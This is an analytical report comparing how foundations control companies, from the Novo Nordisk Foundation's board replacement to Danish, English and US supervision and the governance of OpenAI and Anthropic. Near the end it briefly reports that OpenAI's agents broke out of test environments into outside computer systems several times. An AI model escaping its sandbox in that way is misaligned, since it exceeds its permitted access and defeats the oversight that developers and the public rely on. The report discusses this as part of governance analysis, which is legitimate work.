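Sørensen did give up the chair of Novo Holdings, the company that casts the foundation's votes. Novo Holdings announced that his successor, Lars Green, also sits on the foundation's board. Green oversees the votes that keep Sørensen in office at Novo Nordisk, but is himself overseen by the foundation's board, which Sørensen chairs. Kutay works for Green at Novo Holdings and serves under Sørensen at Novo Nordisk. Any of them may be willing to criticise Sørensen, but they all have a reason to be careful.

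Having the same person chair both boards has advantages in a crisis. When Sørensen agrees to something, Doustdar can be fairly confident that the owner will too, and the two boards are unlikely to spend another summer in fruitless talks. Sørensen also knows the business far better than most foundation chairs could.

This arrangement leaves the company without an independent judge of its board. If the recovery fails, the foundation's directors will have to decide whether Sørensen, their own chair, is to blame, and he will lead their meetings unless he steps aside. The company's other directors know that he leads the body that can replace them, and they have seen seven of their predecessors leave the board. He also chairs the committee on people and governance and is responsible for finding his own successor.

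Outside investors may also disagree with the foundation about how much the company should pay out each year or how much risk it should take, even though both want it to do well. An independent chair could speak for the investors on such questions. Sørensen has promised to be fair and may well keep his promise, but the investors cannot remove him if he breaks it.

Hansmann and Thomsen's index of managerial distance would miss this problem because it counts the people the two boards share but ignores their positions, and a shared chair matters more than a shared junior director. The Hershey trust and its chocolate company also share a chair, with no time limit beyond the trustees' ordinary terms. The question also arises at OpenAI, where the foundation and company boards overlap.

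Sørensen intends to leave between late 2027 and late 2028. This time limit makes his double role easier to defend, but it isn't binding. Shareholders vote on the company's directors every March, and the foundation has enough votes to decide the result, so only the foundation can hold him to the date.

### How investors responded

Novo Nordisk's shares traded 2.4 per cent lower on the day of the announcement. They had already lost 56 per cent in a year, so a drop of this size is weak evidence of what investors thought of the news. Investors may also have expected both a faster recovery and worse treatment of minority shareholders, which might have left the price about where it was.

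When the directors announced their departure, the shares were down just over 40 per cent since the start of the year. Three weeks later, on 10 November, they were down 51 per cent. This further fall cannot be put down to the new board, because in the same period the company made a surprise bid for Metsera, a smaller developer of obesity drugs, and President Trump was pressing for lower drug prices.

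Norway's state fund, Novo Nordisk's third-largest shareholder, abstained from voting on all the foundation's candidates in November 2025 without saying why, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). A pension fund for Californian teachers planned to vote against them, according to Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025).

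The Norwegian fund abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection. Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*, also reports that under its voting guidelines the fund expects boards to be independent, to avoid conflicts of interest.

In June 2025 the fund owned 1.79 per cent of the company, a stake worth $5.54 billion. Because these were B shares, they carried only about 0.6 per cent of the votes. Even if every outside investor had voted against Sørensen, he would have won by more than three to one. The fund could therefore register a complaint without putting the recovery at risk, which may be why it abstained instead of voting no.

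Such complaints matter only if they make investors less willing to hold the shares. When a Financial Times reporter asked Sørensen whether the foundation's power might scare other shareholders away, he replied, "I certainly don't hope so." Novo Nordisk could take the risk because it funded itself. It had been buying back its shares until it suspended the programme in 2025, so it had little need for new investors.

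### Carlsberg's opposite course

Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks the affair could harm foreign investors' view of every Danish foundation that owns a listed company. His comments appear in Kongskov (2026), *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, an article in the business newspaper Børsen that is mainly about the Carlsberg Foundation.

The Carlsberg Foundation's chair, Majken Schultz, said in the article that she would never do what Sørensen had done. The Novo affair had confirmed to her that her foundation should do the opposite. She wants the foundation to understand the brewery's market and to have advisers ready in case of a crisis. She also thinks the company should know beforehand about any limits the foundation will not let it cross.

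This is a sensible alternative, and it deals with the weakest part of Sørensen's case. A foundation that follows the market closely and states its limits early is less likely to suddenly want to replace almost the whole board. It can also change directors gradually at annual meetings.

But Schultz was speaking when Carlsberg had no comparable emergency, and she had an interest in reassuring its investors. A scientific academy appoints her foundation's board, which is therefore less likely than the Novo Nordisk Foundation's to include a former chief executive of the company who could take the job. And if the brewery's directors ignored the limits, her foundation would have to replace them too as a last resort, though it could choose an outsider to lead the new board.

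### Novo Nordisk after the change

The company's results got worse before they improved. In February 2026 its market value fell to its lowest level since before American regulators approved Wegovy in June 2021, and the company expected sales to shrink that year. But a pill version of Wegovy, launched in January, sold well. Doctors had written more than 5 million prescriptions for it by August, according to Calatayud's *Novo Nordisk verkürzt Namen auf Novo*. In September the company shortened its everyday name to Novo.

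On 4 November 2026 Novo Nordisk raised its forecast for the second time in three months. It now expected sales and adjusted operating profit to end the year between 2 per cent lower and 2 per cent higher, after earlier forecasting a fall of up to 6 per cent. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reported that the shares rose by 4.5 per cent.

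The quarterly figures were more mixed than the forecast. Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* reports that adjusted operating profit rose by 27 per cent, but unadjusted profit fell by 9 per cent. The difference was 8.7 billion kroner of write-downs, about half on an experimental heart drug and half on manufacturing. The manufacturing write-down fits Sørensen's complaint that the company had expanded too far, although it doesn't prove that a different board would have stopped sooner. Some investors also worried about disappointing trial results for CagriSema, the company's next obesity drug.

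The new board deserves little credit for the recovery so far. The pill went on sale within weeks after the new directors arrived, so the company had developed it under the old ones, who also appointed Doustdar and approved his job cuts. The new board may have helped him move faster, but nobody can know what he would have done under Lund. The new board's decisions about research and factories will take years to show in the results.

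Senior managers have continued to leave. The finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will leave at the end of December 2026 after 27 years with the company. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) counts him as the eighth member of the top management team to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025. One would expect such turnover under an owner that wanted change, but it also removes people who knew the business well enough to disagree with Sørensen.

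Lundbeck (2026), another foundation-controlled Danish drug company, announced in October that it intends to make Jørgensen, the first to lose his job, its chair. Green, who chairs Novo Holdings, was on Lundbeck's board in 2025. The leading Danish foundations evidently draw on a small circle of people, which helps them find experienced directors but makes it harder to find directors with no ties to each other.

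### Control used for commercial recovery

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power over the company to replace the board in 24 days, without a lawsuit, a regulator's order or the support of outside investors, and the change lasted. The foundation had three advantages that OpenAI's nonprofit lacked in 2023, when Altman's dismissal lasted only days: it had an experienced replacement ready, it had the new chief executive's back, and the company did not depend on an investor who could hire away its staff.

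The foundation used this power to restore growth. That was a proper use, because one of its two aims is to give its companies a stable base, and a stronger company can pay for more research grants. But the old directors' alleged fault was losing sales to a competitor, which any profit-seeking owner would have held against them. Nobody in the dispute accused them of neglecting patients or science. Outside investors wanted the same recovery and objected only to how the foundation pursued it.

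A foundation that replaced its company's directors for putting profit ahead of safety would find the decision harder to justify. Sørensen could point to a lost lead, a collapsed share price and 9,000 redundancies. Directors who neglect safety may have excellent sales figures until something goes wrong, and investors who were content to abstain at Novo Nordisk would have a financial reason to defend them.

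## State supervision in Denmark, England and the United States

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced its company's directors without anyone's permission, but no shareholder can replace the foundation's own board. If board members overpay themselves or neglect the charter, the state is usually the only outside body that can act. Denmark and England each give this job to a specialist agency. In the United States, state attorneys general share it with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority.

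The table compares what these supervisors can do about a controlling body. The English column covers only charities.

| | Denmark | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | Danish Business Authority | Charity Commission | State attorney general, and the IRS for tax |
| Information it receives | Audited annual report, covering pay, deals with insiders and grant policy | Annual return and accounts, and more on demand | Annual tax return, including pay; state filings vary |
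| Can it remove board members? | Yes | Yes, after opening an inquiry | The attorney general can ask a court; the IRS cannot |
| Must it approve a change of purpose? | Yes | Yes, if the charity is a company | Usually a court must for a trust; rules for nonprofit corporations vary |
| Can it stop a sale of the company? | Yes, if the sale would endanger the foundation or conflict with its charter | It can restrict transactions during an inquiry | The attorney general can ask a court |
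| Can it overrule the company's business decisions? | No | No | No |
| Who else may sue? | The founder, and anyone with special rights under the charter | Trustees and people with an interest in the charity, usually with permission | Fellow trustees, donors in some states, and a few others |

### Denmark

The Danish Business Authority supervises enterprise foundations, and another agency supervises foundations without a business. Every enterprise foundation must have an outside auditor and produce an annual report. The authority publishes these reports and checks a random sample (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen, 2024, *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe*).

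The Danish authority can remove one director or the whole board, and can reduce directors' fees that are out of proportion to their work, according to *Erhvervsdrivende fonde*, a guide by the accounting firm BDO. In practice, the authority prefers removing directors to seeking criminal charges. A foundation's chair may not also be chief executive of a company the foundation controls, but the rule doesn't stop the chair from chairing the company's board, as Lars Rebien Sørensen does at Novo Nordisk.

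A small case shows how these powers work. In July 2016 a lawyer for the heirs of a foundation's founder complained to the authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen). The foundation held all the votes in a property company, while the founder had owned three-quarters of its shares, all non-voting. In 2014 and 2015 the foundation gave the company 350,000 kroner, and the company paid the founder the same amount in dividends, as well as half the rent on his flat. After he died in January 2016, a woman who had lived there with him joined the foundation's board. That year the foundation gave her a grant and a loan, and the company kept paying half the rent.

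Erhvervsstyrelsen (2017) found all these benefits unlawful. A Danish foundation may not return money to its founder, or give its directors more than normal pay, even if the money passes through a company first. The authority decided that the foundation should reclaim 446,000 kroner from the founder's estate and 391,000 kroner from the woman, a total of 837,000 kroner (about €113,000), plus interest. It held the two other directors, both retired accountants, liable for anything the foundation could not recover. They resigned before the final decision, but the authority still declared them unfit to serve on that board.

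The case took fourteen months, and part of the claim was against the estate whose heirs had made the complaint. The authority could not decide whether the company had also overpaid the founder and the woman as its managers, because it could not tell how much work they had done. It also made no finding about the company's change of business, which may have been sensible but was probably a bigger departure from what the founder had built than the rent on a flat. The charter required the foundation to keep the business running in the founder's spirit, but the company had left its original trade in 2003 and now only let out one building.

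In another case, Erhvervsstyrelsen (2018) ordered a board to recover an unlawful grant and charge interest on a loan that had lasted four years. It rejected any defence of good faith because directors should know that they may not make grants to themselves.

The authority has also ordered foundations to give more away. Eldar and Ørberg describe one that had earned good returns for years without making any grants. It argued that its companies needed the money because competition was fierce, but the authority looked at its large surplus and ordered it to start making grants. Another foundation had spent all its income on a holiday house that its own directors mainly used, and had to sell it after the authority intervened.

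In the case of the foundation that spent only about 3 per cent of its company's surplus on its stated purposes, the authority said that the board should have used its votes to obtain a larger dividend. A Danish supervisor does not regulate the company and cannot set its dividend, but it can influence the company by telling the foundation to vote for a dividend and removing foundation directors who refuse.

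Danish tax law adds some pressure in the same direction. A foundation that makes charitable grants can also deduct some of the money it saves. This extra deduction could be up to 25 per cent of the grants until 2016, but the limit is now 4 per cent.

The authority does not tell companies which products to make or whom to hire. Foundation supervisors elsewhere in Europe generally follow the same policy, and there is a good case for it. Officials would probably have been no better than Novo Nordisk's managers at deciding in the 1990s whether to continue developing GLP-1 drugs. But the policy also makes it easy for a board to defend neglecting the foundation's purpose if it can describe the neglect as a business decision.

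Courts also limit the authority. In October 2018 Erhvervsstyrelsen ordered a foundation's board to balance its grants among the purposes in its charter, and the board accepted the order. Six months later, in a case listed in eLov's *Afgørelser til Erhvervsfondsloven § 77*, the Danish Supreme Court held that there was no legal basis for requiring a foundation to give equally to purposes of equal rank. The earlier order may still have been lawful, since balanced grants need not be equal, but because the board accepted it, no court decided the question.

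The Danish authority has more control over a foundation's purpose than over its grants. It must approve changes to the charter and any decision that could endanger the foundation or lead it to break the charter. If the Hershey trust had been a Danish foundation whose charter required it to keep the chocolate company, its trustees would have needed the authority's approval before inviting bids in 2002, rather than leaving the legal argument for later.

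According to Ørberg and colleagues, most scholars think a foundation's purpose may be changed only if it is impossible or seriously unsuitable, while others would accept any good reason. A government bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), would allow a change when the purpose is difficult to follow or has become "uhensigtsmæssig" (inappropriate or impractical). This test looks somewhat looser than the majority view, and a foundation that found its purpose expensive might try to take advantage of it.

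### England

An English charity can control a business in two main ways. It can own a trading company, which earns money for the charity, usually by donating its profits, or it can make a social investment, which serves the charity's purpose directly and also earns a return.

Until 2016, trustees who made a risky social investment with a low expected return could be accused of neglecting their duty to protect the charity's money. The Charities (Protection and Social Investment) Act made clear that they may accept a lower return if the investment furthers the charity's purpose. They may also leave profits in the company if they can explain how this helps the purpose.

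The Charity Commission's main powers come from the Charities Act 2011. It can open an inquiry under section 46, and other sections let it demand evidence and documents. Once an inquiry is open, the Commission can suspend trustees, restrict the charity's transactions and appoint an interim manager. It can remove trustees under section 79 and order specific action under section 84. In principle, it could order the trustees to use the charity's votes to replace a company's directors. This would be drastic, because the Commission is not supposed to run charities itself.

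Eldar and Ørberg credit the Commission with closely monitoring whether socially oriented companies keep to their missions. Their evidence is mostly a list of its powers, and they give no example of a company that returned to its purpose because the Commission intervened. The Commission is clearly better equipped than an American attorney general to investigate a charity's trustees, but that doesn't show it can keep a company to its purpose.

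These powers do not cover a company that has a public purpose but is not a charity, such as the Scott Trust. A business can become a community interest company, a legal form that limits dividends and asset transfers and has its own regulator. But no law requires a company to take this form just because it claims to serve the public. A British AI developer could write a mission into its articles, let a board of trustees choose its directors, and still have no public supervisor responsible for the mission.

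### United States

American federal law relies on limits that tax officials can check from a tax return. In 1965 a Treasury report described foundations that served their donors' business interests and put off charitable spending, and Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Eldar and Ørberg point out that the report's evidence was mostly anecdotal. They add that it looked only at private foundations and did not claim that other charities were free of the same problems.

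The United States enforces its 1969 limit on business holdings with a tax so high that few foundations would choose to pay it. If a private foundation has 30 per cent of a company's voting shares and the limit is 20 per cent, the extra 10 per cent is an excess holding. If those extra shares are worth $100 million and the foundation doesn't sell them in time, the tax can eventually reach 200 per cent of their value, or $200 million.

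A private foundation must also distribute about 5 per cent of its assets each year, whether or not it has a good use for the money. The Hershey school spends a much smaller share, but the rule does not apply to schools.

In 2018 Congress created an exception for foundations such as the one that owns Newman's Own, the food company started by the actor Paul Newman. A private foundation may now own a whole business if it meets three main conditions:

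- It holds all the voting rights.
- The business passes all its net operating income to the foundation.
- The foundation's major donors and their families do not control both the foundation and the business.

These conditions prevent most of the abuses that worried Congress in 1969, but they also rule out outside investors and make it hard to pay for long-term research out of profits. Novo Nordisk could not have developed its obesity drugs under them. The exception also doesn't regulate what the business does. A salad-dressing company could double its profits by using worse ingredients and still comply, as long as the money reached the foundation.

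Private foundations can also make program-related investments, such as cheap loans to businesses in poor areas. The main aim must be charitable, and the foundation must monitor how the business uses the money. Eldar and Ørberg know of no private foundation that has gained control of a company through such an investment.

Most of these limits do not apply to public charities, which include hospitals, universities and organisations with many donors. A public charity can control a large company with outside investors and need not distribute a minimum amount each year. The IRS may tax a charity's business income if it is unrelated to its charitable purpose, but charities have interpreted "related" broadly. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, could treat revenue from ChatGPT as related to its mission of developing AI for the public's benefit.

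Federal law therefore bars a foundation with one rich donor from controlling even a small listed company, but lets a public charity control one of the most valuable companies in the world with much less federal scrutiny. This is odd because the number of donors has little to do with how much harm a company could do, or how much its investors would gain, if it abandoned its purpose.

State attorneys general have to fill this gap. They have broad powers over charities and can ask a court to remove trustees, recover money or block a transaction. They can also negotiate, as they did in the Hershey settlements and with OpenAI. Jones argues that they could in theory make a charity put the public benefit ahead of its company's profits. But Eldar and Ørberg describe state enforcement as weak and infrequent.

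### Who else may sue

Private lawsuits could help when a supervisor does nothing, but all three countries restrict them. In Denmark, the founder and anyone given a special interest by the charter may sue a foundation that neglects its purpose, but the people the foundation is meant to help generally may not. Lawsuits are expensive, so a worried donor is more likely to complain to the authority, as the heirs did in 2016.

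The best-known American ruling on this question concerned the Hershey school's alumni association. In 2002 the trust agreed to reforms with the attorney general, and a new agreement replaced them in 2003. The association thought the new terms were too weak and asked the Orphans' Court to restore the old ones. The court dismissed the case because the association lacked standing, meaning the legal right to bring it. An appeal court disagreed, holding that the former pupils had a special interest in the trust.

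In December 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court agreed with the Orphans' Court. It reasoned that the association itself would neither gain nor lose from the result. The deed gave the association no role in running the trust, its members' attachment to the school was not a legal interest, and the attorney general already represented the public.

This rule is sensible because if anyone who cared strongly about a charity could sue it, the charity might spend its money on lawyers instead of children. But the attorney general had signed the agreement that the association wanted to challenge, so he was unlikely to challenge it himself. The current pupils had the strongest interest in the outcome, but they were poorly placed to sue because they were children and depended on the school for their homes.

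English law is more flexible about who can bring a case. "Any person interested in the charity" may start one about how the trustees run it, and so may the trustees themselves, but they usually need the Charity Commission's permission. If the Commission refuses, they can ask a High Court judge. This filters out weak cases without giving the Commission the final say. A former pupil would still have to show a greater interest in the school than an ordinary member of the public has, and might fail. Even so, a similar rule in Pennsylvania would have let a judge consider whether the association's complaint was serious enough to hear.

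### Overpaid directors and an abandoned purpose

Suppose a foundation controls a company that exists to make hearing aids for people who cannot afford ordinary ones. The foundation's five directors each take a fee of $500,000 a year, although $100,000 would be normal. They then let the company drop its cheap model and sell only expensive ones, which doubles its profit.

The excessive fees come to $2 million a year. In Denmark, they would appear in the foundation's annual report, and the authority could compare them with fees at similar foundations. It could then require the directors to repay the excess with interest, and could remove them if necessary.

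In England, the directors would be charity trustees, who can normally be paid for serving only if the charity's governing document, the Commission or a court allows it. Without that permission, any fee would be barred, so the Commission would not have to decide what a reasonable fee was.

In the United States, the foundation would probably be a public charity, since a private foundation could not easily control the company. The IRS can tax people who use their influence over a public charity to overpay themselves. The directors would owe 25 per cent of the excess, or $500,000 between them, and would have to return the $2 million with interest. If they did not return it, they would owe a further 200 per cent, or $4 million. An attorney general could also ask a court to remove them.

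The abandoned purpose is much harder to deal with. In Denmark, the outcome would depend on the charter's wording. If the charter required the foundation to maintain the company and support charities for deaf people, dropping the cheap model would break no rule, and higher profits would make it easier to pay reasonable grants. If it required the company to make affordable hearing aids, the authority could demand an explanation. The directors would reply that the cheap model was losing money and might have ruined the company. To reject that explanation, officials would have to judge the company's costs and forecasts, which they normally leave to its board.

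English trustees might have an even simpler defence. They could stop treating the company as a social investment and run it as a trading company that raises money for the charity. If they spent the extra profit on hearing aids for poor people, the change could be lawful and might help more people. The Commission could check whether the trustees had considered the decision properly, but would have little reason to insist on the cheap model.

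In the United States, the IRS would ask whether the sales were still related to the charity's purpose. The charity could reasonably argue that they were, because expensive hearing aids also help people to hear. If the IRS disagreed, it would probably send the charity a tax bill, which would not bring back the cheap model. The attorney general could accuse the directors of breaching their duty to the charity, but the court would face the same dispute about costs and forecasts as the Danish officials.

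Supervisors handle the fees better than the abandoned purpose because they can compare the fees with a normal rate, identify who received the money, and undo most of the harm. Even then they need good records. Without them, the Danish authority could not assess the managers' pay in the 2017 case. When the company abandons its purpose, no money is missing and its accounts look better than before. The people who lose most are those who would have bought a cheap hearing aid, and they may not know that the company ever planned to serve them.

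The founder could make the second problem more like the first by setting a measurable requirement that a supervisor could check from sales records, such as selling half of the company's hearing aids below a certain price. The requirement might become outdated as technology changed, so the charter would need to allow revisions with the supervisor's approval. Setting such a requirement would be much harder at an AI developer, because a supervisor could not judge from any single number whether the company had been careful enough.

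### Political motives and small staffs

Voters elect the attorney general in most American states, and Mike Fisher's campaign against the Hershey sale shows how elections can influence supervision. Too little supervision may be a more common problem. Eldar and Ørberg note that an attorney general has less reason to supervise a large charity that works far beyond the state, because most of its beneficiaries live elsewhere. An attorney general might therefore act quickly to save a local factory but do little about a company that neglected a duty to the whole world.

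Danish and English supervisors are not elected. A Danish foundation has four weeks to take a supervisor's decision to an appeals board, and English charities can challenge many of the Charity Commission's decisions before a tribunal. These appeals give some protection against a supervisor with a political motive, but they are less useful when the supervisor does too little, since there may be no decision to appeal.

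Unelected regulators can face political pressure too. The Danish Business Authority is part of the business ministry, and an official there might hesitate to remove the board of a foundation that controlled one of the country's largest employers. There is no evidence here that this has happened, but the published cases above involved much smaller sums than a case at such a company would.

The number of organisations to supervise also matters. Denmark has around 1,100 enterprise foundations, whereas the Charity Commission has about 170,000 charities on its register and the IRS has well over a million exempt organisations. No agency could study each one's business closely, so most agencies have to wait for a complaint or a news story, as the Danish authority did with the heirs' letter and Pennsylvania's attorney general did with the golf course.

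One inexpensive remedy is to make better use of people who already see the records. Under the Danish bill of 2026, a foundation's auditor would have to tell the authority at once about any significant breach of the act or the charter. Contracts between a foundation and its directors would have to be on market terms, approved by the board and documented in a written record. Both rules would help a small staff find self-dealing, but they would be less useful for detecting a change in the company's purpose, because an auditor examines the accounts and may have no view on whether a product still serves the people it was meant for.

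Small staffs help explain why American tax law depends so heavily on fixed percentages. A Danish-style duty to make "reasonable" distributions takes more time and judgement to enforce, and Eldar and Ørberg doubt that American authorities could currently do so. The legal scholars Lloyd Mayer and Brendan Wilson have proposed independent state agencies with federal funding, which would reduce both the shortage of staff and the influence of elections.

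More accountants and lawyers would help a supervisor catch overpaid directors and hidden grants. To judge whether an AI developer had released a dangerous product too early, the supervisor would also need engineers who could question the company's safety tests, and a legal right to see the results before the release.

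## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements compare with the precedents

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose it. In return, the charity that controls OpenAI accepted a list of terms. Anthropic has no such agreement with a public official. It relies on a trust it designed, whose current powers it described in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public.

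### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the company run its own affairs while the nonprofit paid for work in health care, education and science. It changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation.

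The foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, warns that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. The concern is fair, though the foundation's ordinary stake already gives it much the same reason.

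The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. While the foundation holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell control or a material part of its assets, or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. These terms appear in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025).

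The foundation can also remove directors, but it shares that power with investors. Shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes against a removal, holders of about 90 per cent of the remaining shares must vote for it (66.7 ÷ 74). If new share issues cut the foundation's stake to 20 per cent, that figure would fall to about 83 per cent. Investors still could not choose the replacements, so removing directors would not give them control of the board.

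Most of the people who hold these powers sit on both boards. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors were also directors of the company. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They may be useful to a company considering a stock market listing in 2027, but their appointment did not make the two boards any more separate.

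According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board tried to do so in 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman, but his return supports Weissman's conclusion. The board now consists largely of the company's own directors, so it seems less likely to try again.

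### What the attorneys general required

The most important term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. On other matters they may balance the two, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. Not For Private Gain criticizes the strict rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict. There will be other disputes about which decisions count as safety decisions. Delaying a release for more tests clearly does, but directors could describe a choice between funding safety research and a new product as ordinary budgeting.

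A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can demand changes or stop a release, even when the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under these terms.

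The chair's position resembles the Guardian's arrangement, in which the chair of the trust observes the media group's board without voting. It also gives the chair a way to get information, whereas the published terms of the Hershey settlements did not say how a dissenting trustee could do so. But only the chair has the right to attend, so the committee's other members depend on what Kolter and the managers pass on. The fullest statement of the committee's powers is apparently in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

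The foundation also gets continuing free access to the company's research, models and staff, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two boards disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This right is formally strong, but to enforce it, directors who sit on both boards would have to demand for the foundation what they had refused as directors of the company.

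California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in its appointment rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense, but has no veto under the memorandum and would have to go to court to stop one. The memorandum also does not prevent the foundation's board from giving up its Class N shares, which would probably count as a change of control but is not listed by name.

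OpenAI's foundation must give three weeks' notice before selling control of its company, which is less than the 30 days' notice Hershey's trustees must give before a large property deal. A sale of OpenAI would take months to negotiate and would be unlikely to stay secret, but three weeks is a short time to study its effect on safety.

Local interests were also part of these negotiations, as they were when Mike Fisher fought the Hershey sale. Delaware's attorney general says her office represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity", but California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and economic growth in the state, and its first term keeps both headquarters there. None of this conflicts with safety, but an official who has just praised the jobs a company provides may be reluctant to ask a court to halt its main product.

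### Which terms OpenAI has met

Some terms took effect with the restructuring, while others fell due during the following year. The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Term | Due | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Company's charter puts the mission first on safety and security | At the restructuring | Met |
| Only the foundation appoints company directors | At the restructuring | Met |
| Safety committee belongs to the foundation; its chair stays off the company board | At the restructuring | Met |
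| A second foundation director stays off the company board | 28 October 2026 | Probably met |
| Contract giving the safety committee an approval right, with a copy to California | No date; copy due "promptly" | Unconfirmed |
| Public report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year | Unconfirmed |
| Training in their separate duties for directors on both boards | Every year | Unconfirmed |
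| Meetings with California's attorney general | Twice a year for foundation directors, quarterly for company executives | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI appears to have met the deadline for a second separate director seven weeks early. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. Vélez and Vince had joined both the foundation's board and the company's. News reports about Christiano mention only the foundation's board, but none states outright that he will stay off the company's.

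California's clause is also ambiguous, because it refers to "at least one current" foundation director besides the committee's chair. Read literally, that could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not on it then. Delaware's version requires two foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, and California's office probably meant the same.

Christiano was a strong choice. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten the people who made it. When he joined the board, he wrote publicly that there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the near future, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce it to an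 acceptable level. A director who holds that view is unlikely to simply approve whatever the managers propose. But he is only one member of a committee, and most of the board's directors also serve the company.

The committee has the final say on releases, including Astra, a model OpenAI deployed that September. By then OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and into outside computer systems several times, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The committee may still have acted, but it publishes no reasons for its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed any release.

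Except for the public report, the unconfirmed terms are also the hardest to check, because the training and the meetings take place in private. The company's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, which is an odd way to teach foundation directors when to resist the company.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust holds a single Class T share with no right to profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake. The share mainly gives the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust began in 2023 with the right to choose one of five directors, which was to rise in stages to three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now elects four of seven. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief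 executive of Novartis, joined the board.

The trust has five seats. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic puts it, and no trustee may have a financial stake in the company. In October 2026 there were four trustees, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
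- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined that October

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise its trustees are meant to have. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Hershey's trustees promised for years to recruit experts in education before doing so. Anthropic's trust could fill its empty seat with someone who can judge a safety test.

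The trustees advise the company's leaders, but to stop a release or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, they would have to act through the four directors they elect, who could outvote the other three. Those directors must balance the mission against shareholders' returns, even on safety, because Anthropic has described no rule like OpenAI's that makes the mission the only consideration. Anthropic's safety committee also belongs to the company board. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

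### Who can overrule the trustees

Enough shareholders acting together could always overrule Anthropic's trustees. Before the listing, the company's charter let shareholders change the trust's rights with 85 per cent of the votes, not counting the trust's own. Certain majorities among holders of preferred shares, the kind early investors usually buy, would also have been enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, on the website ailabwatch, lists these thresholds.

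The stock market listing moved much of this power to the founders. The seven co-founders hold one Class F share through a company they own. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the share's votes. If no majority agrees, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. Employees hold another class of shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. These evidently include overruling the trust, because Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees can do so together.

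The trustees pass Eldar and Ørberg's test for members of a controlling body because they have no financial stake, but the people who can overrule them fail it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders each held between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares, including some options. At the offer price of $83, those holdings are worth about $20 billion each, or $141 billion for all seven founders. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which weakens their financial motive but would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

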